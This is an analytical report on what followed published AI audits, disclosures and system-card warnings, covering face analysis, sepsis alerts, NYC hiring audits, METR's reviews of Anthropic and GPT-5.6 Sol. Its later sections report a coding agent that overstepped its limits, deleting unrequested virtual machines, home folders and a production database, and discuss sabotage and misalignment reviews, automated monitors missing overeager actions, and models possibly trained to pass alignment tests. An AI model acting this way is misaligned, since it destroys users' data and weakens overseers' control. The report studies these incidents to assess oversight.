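In one large city, departments could spend up to a five-figure sum with almost no central oversight. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI technologies outside the formal process. They didn't count purchases, so "most" is an impression from the interviews, but it is plausible, since useful chatbots are free or cost a few dollars a month. Three of the seven cities had responded by creating a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools.

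The study also contains a rare example of disclosure changing how a deployer used a system. A vendor of autonomous drones was open about the technology's limitations, and the city refined its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate. This suggests that a deployer will act on a limitation specific enough to turn into a rule. But the vendor told the city directly, so the example is not evidence that publishing limitations has the same effect.

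### A form that vendors use to advertise

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined what vendors write on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of the answers. The researchers read 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They recruited interviewees from coalition members and from agencies that were evaluating or using AI, and they volunteered in the coalition themselves.

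Vendors explained what a product was for much better than how well it worked. Sixteen of the 39 forms earned the top mark for describing intended uses and their limits. Twenty-one contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used public data, so an agency could not easily compare two products.

The interviews help explain this. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and another wanted to show how its product differed from the competition. When asked about performance, several vendors cited business benefits, such as cutting report-writing time by 70% to 90%. Because these statements come from the publishers themselves, they are unusually direct support for the view that disclosure serves the publisher's reputation.

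Making the forms public also gave vendors a reason to write less. One pointed out that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything it told a government. Others didn't have the answers because they had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and didn't know what data it was trained on. The model developer's system card might answer some of an agency's questions, but only if the agency knows which model the product uses.

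Agency staff wanted different things from the form. A finance specialist didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem, while an AI programme manager was always thinking about training data and possible harm to women and people of colour.

When the answers lacked detail, agencies often relied on certificates such as SOC 2, an outside auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. Such a certificate doesn't show whether a chatbot gives residents the right answer. Agencies probably like these certificates because an outsider issues them and a busy official can check for one in a minute.

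Neither study ranks documents against price in importance, but four of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed described decisions not to buy an AI system because it was too expensive.

Some agencies found the FactSheet useful for starting a conversation with vendors. When a vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", an official could describe the city's plans and ask again. One privacy specialist said a vendor was willing to give an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it.

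Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification only on these forms, because the forms are often advertisements and certification would officially endorse them.

### Hospitals and the HTI-1 rule

Federal rules gave American hospitals much of the information that cities had to ask for. The HTI-1 regulation covers predictive tools in certified health-record software, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. Since January 2025, the software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performs. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, the National Law Review reports.

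The descriptions had to be in plain language, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the software could put them behind a link. A nurse who saw a sepsis alert might not see how often such alerts were wrong. A hospital committee deciding whether to switch the alert on had more time to read the description.

In December 2025, about a year after the duty began, the health department's technology office (ONC) proposed removing it. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter to ONC about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

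Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC retreated from much of its wider plan, dropping 14 of the 60 criteria for certified software instead of the 34 it had proposed. But the final rule, HTI-5, which ONC issued on 26 October 2026, still removes the source attributes and ends a requirement that developers manage the risks of these tools. The rule, published on 28 October as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect mostly on 27 December, with the rest following on 1 January 2027.

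"Lack of demonstrated clinical utility" could mean that researchers looked for a benefit and found none, or that nobody had looked. A year is also a short time to find a benefit. Hospitals don't replace their record systems every year, and a committee that rejected a bad tool because of its attributes would leave little trace in patients' records. Still, it is fair to ask supporters of a costly duty to show that someone uses the result. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an expected saving of $1.55 billion, but that figure is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the attributes cost.

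The repeal could provide better evidence than the rule did. Developers may keep showing the attributes voluntarily, and hospitals may demand them in contracts. If hospitals value the information, most developers should keep publishing it, because hospitals would take its absence as a bad sign. If nearly all developers drop it and lose no customers, that would suggest that hospitals weren't using it much, or that switching to another record system is too difficult.

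### Why some deployers run their own tests

One practitioner whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed, the head of an AI start-up, doubted that he could rely on a label for a use as specific as his own. He said he would rather test models himself, as DoorDash did.

Hana's city department had bought a system that listens for gunshots and wanted to know whether it was still working well. The vendor neither shared performance figures nor explained how to measure performance, so Hana and her colleagues had to invent their own measures. Hugo, the chief information officer of another city, welcomed this kind of work because he thought it protected the city against vendors that report selectively and built up the city's expertise.

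Only four of the 19 participants described evaluating systems on their own, while seven thought that monitoring and auditing were the vendor's job. Some worried that they lacked the staff. The vendor may know the system best, but it has little reason to report that its product is getting worse.

Local tests often come too late to affect a purchase. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, and three participants regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. A test after the contract is signed can change how closely staff supervise the system, but it can't change which system they have unless the contract allows the city to leave.

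Local tests also tend to be small. If a city tries a tool on 50 cases and it gets 45 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. A developer's test on thousands of cases would give a far more precise estimate, but those cases may be very different from the city's.

The two kinds of test are most useful together. If a vendor has published an accuracy of 95% and the tool gets only 35 of the city's 50 cases right, bad luck can't explain the difference. Even a small city can detect a gap that large if the vendor has published a number to check, but in the forms that Kuehnert and colleagues read, most vendors had not published one.

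Participants in the city study also wanted someone else to vet AI systems, for instance through an independent certification programme. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a method that could support such a programme. Outside assessors interview the people who design, run and use a system, and people it affects. The assessors also examine the system's data and test results, grade it against a list of good practices, and recommend improvements.

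The researchers tried the method on two real systems: a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six practitioners with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the designers ran the trials themselves and the six experts work in the field that would supply such assessments. The study tested whether assessors could find problems but did not test whether buyers would act on them. A second city considering the same housing tool would learn nothing from the assessment unless someone published the report or shared it with the city.

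## What followed published audits and outside reviews

Companies, customers and regulators have had years to react to a few well-known audits of AI systems, and several months to react to outside reviews of Anthropic. What they did next is fairly easy to find out but harder to attribute to an audit, because they usually had other reasons to act.

### Face analysis after Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sent the companies the results and then published them with the companies' names. In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with Amazon and Kairos added, and they published the comparison in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.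 The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

For lighter-skinned men, every company's error rate was below 1% in both tests.

Amazon's and Kairos's error rates in 2018 were about the same as those of the named companies a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving quickly without the audit, their rates should have been lower. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the table can't show whether they had improved. The comparison also covers only five companies, and IBM said it had already been working on a more accurate version when the audit came out. The named companies may have tuned their software to this particular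 test.

*Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, makes that last explanation less likely. It used a new set of celebrity photographs to measure the gap in error rates between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had released updated software after its own bad result became public. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had named. Microsoft and Amazon therefore both improved after being publicly named, and the improvement carried over to new photographs. This is the best evidence in these cases that publishing a result made a product better.

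The improvement was narrow, though. *Saving Face* found large gaps in Microsoft's and Amazon's systems on tasks other than guessing gender, and suggests that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the task they have publicly failed. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes similar problems in five commercial image-tagging systems, which did worse on people with dark skin.

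The companies ran the software on their own servers, so an app could get the improved version with little or no work by its developer, even if the developer had never heard of the audit. Neither follow-up study recorded whether customers changed supplier. Orlando's police force did end a trial of Amazon's face-recognition system in July 2019, but the city said it had lacked the resources to get the system working.

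Governments and the companies later restricted face recognition. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using it. In June 2020, IBM left the business, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a national law. The three announcements came within days of one another, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The audits had given campaigners good evidence, but the protests over Floyd's murder explain the timing of the announcements much better.

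### A sepsis alert in American hospitals

Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, offers hospitals a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

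Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model in June 2021, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at the threshold the hospital had chosen, the model would have raised an alert in 843 of these, a sensitivity of 33%. It would also have raised an alert in 6,128 stays without sepsis, bringing the total to 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

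Many of the correct alerts would have flagged sepsis that doctors already knew about. Only 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis cases, were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

The Michigan hospital had switched the alerts off in April 2020, more than a year before the study came out. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and set off too many spurious alerts. The hospital therefore acted on its own experience rather than the published study.

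Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In November 2022, 17 months after the study was published, Epic released a second version. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on each hospital's own patients and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. These changes closely match the criticism, but Wong and colleagues were not the only critics. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version had produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The medical news site STAT had also investigated Epic's algorithms in 2021. In September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that treated sepsis prediction software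 as a medical device, which gave Epic another reason to improve the model. The study probably contributed to the redesign, but nobody outside Epic can say how much.

The second version looks better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But performance varied a lot between institutions, and the model still produced a great many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that hospitals test the model locally, which some deployers prefer to do anyway. It also notes that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally, years after the first version's problems became public. Hundreds of hospitals use the second version.

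When few patients develop sepsis, a low share of correct alerts is partly unavoidable. Suppose 7% of patients develop it, and a model catches 80% of them while raising false alarms for 10% of the rest. In 1,000 patients, it would raise 56 correct alerts and 93 false ones. A hospital that read only the published AUC, even an accurate one, would not learn this and could be unprepared for the work the alerts create.

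### New York City's hiring audits

Researchers chose to test face analysis and sepsis alerts, while New York City tried to make testing routine for automated hiring and promotion tools. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

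The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws may make that risky.

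According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let auditors or standards bodies decide how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An audit can leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the summary discloses this. Two employers could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool while both following the rules.

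For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Only 18 of the 391 employers published audits, but the other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and one whose recruiters always make the final decision may conclude that it has nothing to publish. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but only 9% if 200 did. An employer that posts no notice could have no tool, have one it considers exempt, or be hiding a bad result, and an applicant can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call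 this situation "null compliance".

Nearly all of the ratios in the posted audits were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb among American employment lawyers. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools, changed them or decided that the law didn't apply to them. Stopping or changing a tool would be a success for the law, but deciding that the law didn't apply would be the selective silence that Ronald Dye's model predicts. Readers can't tell from the published audits which of these happened.

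The city's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, also had trouble telling these cases apart. New York State's Comptroller, who audits government agencies, examined the department's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 such cases at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The department struggled most with employers that had disclosed nothing.

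The department also did little proactive enforcement and relied on complaints, which works poorly for this law because applicants who don't know that an algorithm rejected them won't know to complain. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the department has agreed to adopt most of them. No one has shown that the audits of the hiring tools themselves led to even a promise of change.

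Wright and colleagues concluded that the law gave ordinary job seekers little practical benefit, because the audits were hard to find and hard to use. An applicant who did find a low ratio would have few options, because the notice must explain how to request another selection process but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Employers could have used the results to choose between vendors, but no study has shown whether they did. The law may have done more good than the public record suggests, since vendors could have fixed their tools before the official audit without disclosing it.

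### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews cover questions that customers would find hard to investigate, such as whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe or are speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic has responded to some of these reviews before the public saw the results. METR reviewed a February 2026 version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, dated 3 March, and METR (2026) expected the public report to be updated to match.

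METR also reviewed the section on automated research in a broader risk report that Anthropic published in February. Its May 2026 review agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because later tests and the lack of any reports of automated research supported it. METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These corrections are modest, but their link to outside review is clearer than in most of the other cases because the changes were to the reviewed document itself.

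METR had also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress. Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) had an updated threshold for automated research and changes to how outsiders review such reports. METR's advice may have contributed, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to revise its rules as its models improved.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. A customer who read only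 the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

The dispute about research speed was over a single threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The events of 2026 came in this order:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic tells the public that AI has made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
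| 12 August to 29 October | METR staff work at Anthropic |
| 2 November | Anthropic files an amended prospectus for its sale of shares, stating that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate that progress is about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
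| 10 November | Anthropic amends the prospectus again and states that it has met the threshold |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less confident than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to its own limit.

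Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put about two and a half full-time staff on its November assessment and took no payment. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI ability, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic's rate of progress had at least doubled.

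It is unclear whether the assessment led to the announcement five days later. Its publication can't have prompted the words "may imminently meet", which Anthropic filed three days before METR published. Anthropic might have known METR's views by then, since METR had been in its offices for eleven weeks and the company had the right to redact the text. But both were also studying the same data, and groups that do so often reach similar conclusions independently.

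Anthropic gave a different reason for its decision, saying it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that this is consistent with the previous day's system card, which concerned one existing model. A company selling shares also has a strong legal reason to be candid, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Crediting METR's publication alone would therefore be a poor inference.

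Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's review of Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same internal access as its own risk team and kept no right to veto publication of their risk analysis. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

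None of this is evidence that customers changed anything. A company that uses Claude to check contracts can't learn how well it does that from the pace of Anthropic's research, so customer behaviour would be the wrong way to judge whether these reviews were useful.

### Published claims as legal evidence

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a request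 for evidence, so it does not show that either company did anything wrong.

Investigators in such an inquiry can check published safety claims that ordinary users can't. If a company says it tests its safeguards thoroughly, they can demand the internal test results and compare them with the public statement. If the two conflict in a way that would matter to customers, the statement itself may be an offence.

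In two earlier cases, regulators challenged companies' claims about their AI products. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a face-recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no racial or gender bias. The company settled. The same year, the Attorney General of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain to customers how it defines and calculates such figures. Hospitals gained better information because the state challenged the advertisement, whether or not they had doubted it themselves.

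The threat of such cases makes publishing a false figure riskier, which should make true figures more believable. It may also encourage companies to be vague. Texas could challenge "less than one in 100,000" because it was a number, and would have had much more trouble challenging "highly accurate". California's SB 53 gives companies a similar reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. Someone harmed by a weakness that a company honestly reported can also use the report to show that the company knew about it.

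### Do audits need users at all?

These cases fit the idea that publication works mainly through companies, regulators and journalists, and affects users only indirectly. When Microsoft repaired its face-analysis software, for example, people outside the company could benefit without having seen, understood or believed the audit.

Studies of more cases give the idea some support. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm over actual or potential harms. Typically, someone discovered a problem, worked out its cause and publicised it before the organisation discussed it and decided what to do. But a study of abandoned algorithms can't show how often publicising a problem leads to no change. *AI auditing* (2024), which compares audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, found that only some led to the accountability the auditors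 wanted. Gender Shades is famous partly because it worked, so it probably makes audits look more effective than they usually are.

Journalists bring audits to more people, but with some loss of accuracy. The Associated Press reported METR's estimate to the general public on the day it was published, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The story's summary said Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted METR's limit to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, included that limit and the range of 1.1 to 2.9, but wrote for specialists, who needed those details less than the general public did.

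Customers may still matter more than they appear to. Amazon could have repaired its software because it feared losing business, and if it acted quickly enough, no customer would have left. A researcher would then see the company respond but not its customers, even though fear of losing them prompted the repair. Epic had less reason to fear losing customers, since hospitals can't easily replace their record systems, and it took 17 months to release a new version. One company is weak evidence, but the delay is consistent with companies acting faster when they could lose customers.

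Companies are also easier to influence when the audit measures something they can fix centrally and outsiders can retest. The error rates in Gender Shades met both conditions. Epic's second version needed each hospital's own data, so how well the fix worked still depended on the customer. Claims about catastrophic risk meet neither condition yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. She adds that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training simply taught it to do well on the test.

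Buolamwini and Gebru notified the companies and also published the results, so the improvements that followed can't show how much each step contributed. To find out what publication adds, researchers could audit 40 similar products, send every company its own results privately, and publish the results for a random half. If both halves improved equally, private notice would have been enough. If only the published half improved, publication would have been necessary, and sales figures could show whether those companies had begun to lose customers before they improved their products.

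## Two cases from 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok

In June 2026 OpenAI warned that its new coding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more likely than the previous one to do things nobody had asked for. Two weeks later OpenAI made the model generally available, and within a day a user reported that it had deleted most of his files. US officials reportedly had their own unfavourable findings about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, while the government was bringing it into federal agencies.

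### The warning

The warning first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners could use the models. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 showed "a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent", though absolute rates remained low. It included this among the five most important things to know, but in the third sentence of an item that begins with hacking, so a reader who skimmed the first sentence of each item would have missed it.

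OpenAI explains the finding in a later section. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three new models, continue recorded coding sessions of its own staff, each from the same point. An automated monitor then graded the last step from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal sessions showed a similar increase. OpenAI attributed most such behaviour to overeagerness and to treating any action as allowed unless the user had clearly forbidden it.

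In one example, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. For coding tasks, especially long ones, OpenAI advised that "it is important for users to supervise the agent's work".

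The card for the general release, dated 9 July, repeated the warning, the example and the advice. OpenAI also reported a test of whether models could finish a task without overwriting a user's data.

| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Failed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 27% |

OpenAI described Sol as still strong on this test and only slightly below GPT-5.5. That fits the scores, but Sol failed about two-fifths more often than GPT-5.5. The test plants data where a model might overwrite it, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary work. A company choosing Luna because it was the cheapest of the three would have had good reason to check the last row.

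OpenAI also cautioned that the results from its own staff's sessions did not directly measure safety for customers, who use the model differently.

### Deleted files and a lost database

OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, after the administration had asked it to delay them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The next day, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted almost everything on his Mac. He was using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in a mode where the model delegates work to other AI agents. During a cleanup task, one of these agents got the location of his home folder wrong and ran a command that permanently deletes files, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Shumer stopped it after it had done most of the damage.

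*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes two more reports. Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, said Sol had emptied the tables of a production database. His screenshot showed a message from the model that it had "mistakenly" run destructive tests. Joey Kudish said Sol had finished his task correctly, then started a cleanup he hadn't requested and deleted files from his home folder. He recovered them from backups.

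On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox or auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). A sandbox confines the model to certain folders and actions unless it gets permission to go further, and auto-review has a second AI agent check requests for that permission. Sol had tried to make the computer's label for the home folder point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

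Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, goes further and claims that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode with no sandbox. Sottiaux's "most commonly" allows for exceptions, and Ticong mentions only Shumer as having acknowledged using full access.

The card had described the general problem well, including carelessness with destructive actions beyond the scope of a task, though it had not predicted this particular mistake with the home folder. The unrequested cleanup in Kudish's case is especially close to the virtual machines example.

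### Which link failed

The warning had been public for two weeks before Shumer lost his files, and OpenAI directed readers to the card for further safety results in its launch post. But the advice to supervise is on page 18 of about 80, and a user could turn on full access without opening the card. Nobody has established whether Shumer, Lemos or Kudish had read the warning, so the failure may have come at the first link, seeing the warning.

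Those who did see it may not have understood what to change, because the passage that recommends supervision doesn't mention full-access mode or the sandbox. Supervision is also weak protection against a command that can delete thousands of files in seconds. A warning such as "Do not give the model full access to a computer without backups" would have been easier to follow.

A reader could also have believed the whole evaluation and reasonably kept using the model as before. Suppose one long session in 10,000 ends in a deletion that takes 20 hours to repair. The average loss is about seven seconds per session, so a user who spends five minutes per session approving the model's requests loses more time than they save. If the same accident destroyed a database that took 2,000 hours to rebuild, the average loss would be 12 minutes, and the approvals would be worthwhile. These invented numbers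 show why a user deciding how much access to give the model needs more information than "low".

There is better evidence of trouble at the last link, acting. In April, before GPT-5.6 came out, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) described how Codex's permission requests frustrated users. Some switched to full access, and others approved commands they didn't fully understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, although such a command can delete files.

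The frustration is understandable. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have needed the user's permission. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. If its judgements were right, a person reviewing the same requests would have approved about 100 for every one that deserved a refusal, and most people would read the later requests less carefully than the first.

OpenAI's staff probably had better access to its safety findings than most customers, yet some still weakened the protections. Staff were more willing to use auto-review, a protection that rarely interrupted them. By the end of April, it accounted for most internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text the model processed. But auto-review missed about one in ten of the overeager actions in a test OpenAI designed.

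Users had also warned one another. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user described losing about 700 gigabytes after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project. The user accepted part of the blame and told others to be careful about full access. Like the system card, the thread could help only people who found it before choosing their settings.

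The most likely explanation is that few users saw the warning, and that those who did had little reason to give up a convenient setting. The public evidence doesn't establish how much each factor contributed. It also doesn't establish how often the warning worked, because users who read the card, kept the sandbox on and lost nothing had no incident to report. The public might have seen the same handful of deletions whether the card had persuaded nine in ten would-be users of full access to keep the sandbox on or had persuaded nobody.

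### Repairs that did not depend on readers

After the deletions, OpenAI promised changes that could protect people who never read the card. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* lists updated developer documentation, guidance towards safer permission modes and extra safeguards. The first item may be a misreading, because Sottiaux's statement, as quoted by Slashdot, refers to the "developer message". These are instructions that the model receives along with the user's request, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed its documentation.

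Vaughan reports that a version of Codex released on 16 July recognises more kinds of dangerous deletion command. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of later reporting by The Decoder, adds that Codex now checks what a command will delete before running it. OpenAI also reportedly fixed a way that full-access mode could turn on unintentionally. If so, some users may have been in full-access mode without choosing it, and even a clear warning about the setting might not have helped them.

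These early repairs changed the tool around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, states that Codex was still using the July versions of Sol and Luna. As with Microsoft's face-analysis software, users could benefit without knowing about the test.

OpenAI had relied less on users to prevent hacking. In the July card, it reported that Sol's safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and accepted that they would sometimes obstruct legitimate work. There is a reason to give users more freedom over their own files, provided they know the risks, because a deleted home folder mostly harms the user, while hacking mostly harms people who never chose to use the model.

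The card seems to have been more useful to journalists than to users. Ticong and The Decoder both used it to show that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before release. The AI Incident Database also lists an article titled *The Warning Was in the Manual*.

### Grok's path into the US government

Grok's case is different because the reported safety findings came from inside the government that was buying it. Official announcements confirm the main purchases, but most public information about the doubts about Grok comes from Wired and the Wall Street Journal, which drew on unnamed officials and internal messages.

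In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the chatbot, not the underlying language model. At the time, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, was preparing to offer them AI tools from several companies. Wired reported that GSA dropped Grok from the plan and that employees thought the posts were the reason.

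| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon gives xAI a contract worth up to $200 million | Official announcement |
| August 2025 | News emerges that GSA has dropped Grok from its planned offering | Wired, from GSA employees |
| August 2025 | GSA staff learn that the White House wants Grok restored | Wired, from an internal email |
| September 2025 | GSA offers Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each | Official announcement |
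| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says Grok will run on Pentagon networks | Public speech |
| February 2026 | xAI agrees to let the military use Grok in classified systems | Axios, from a defence official |
| February 2026 | GSA officials' safety concerns become public | Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources |

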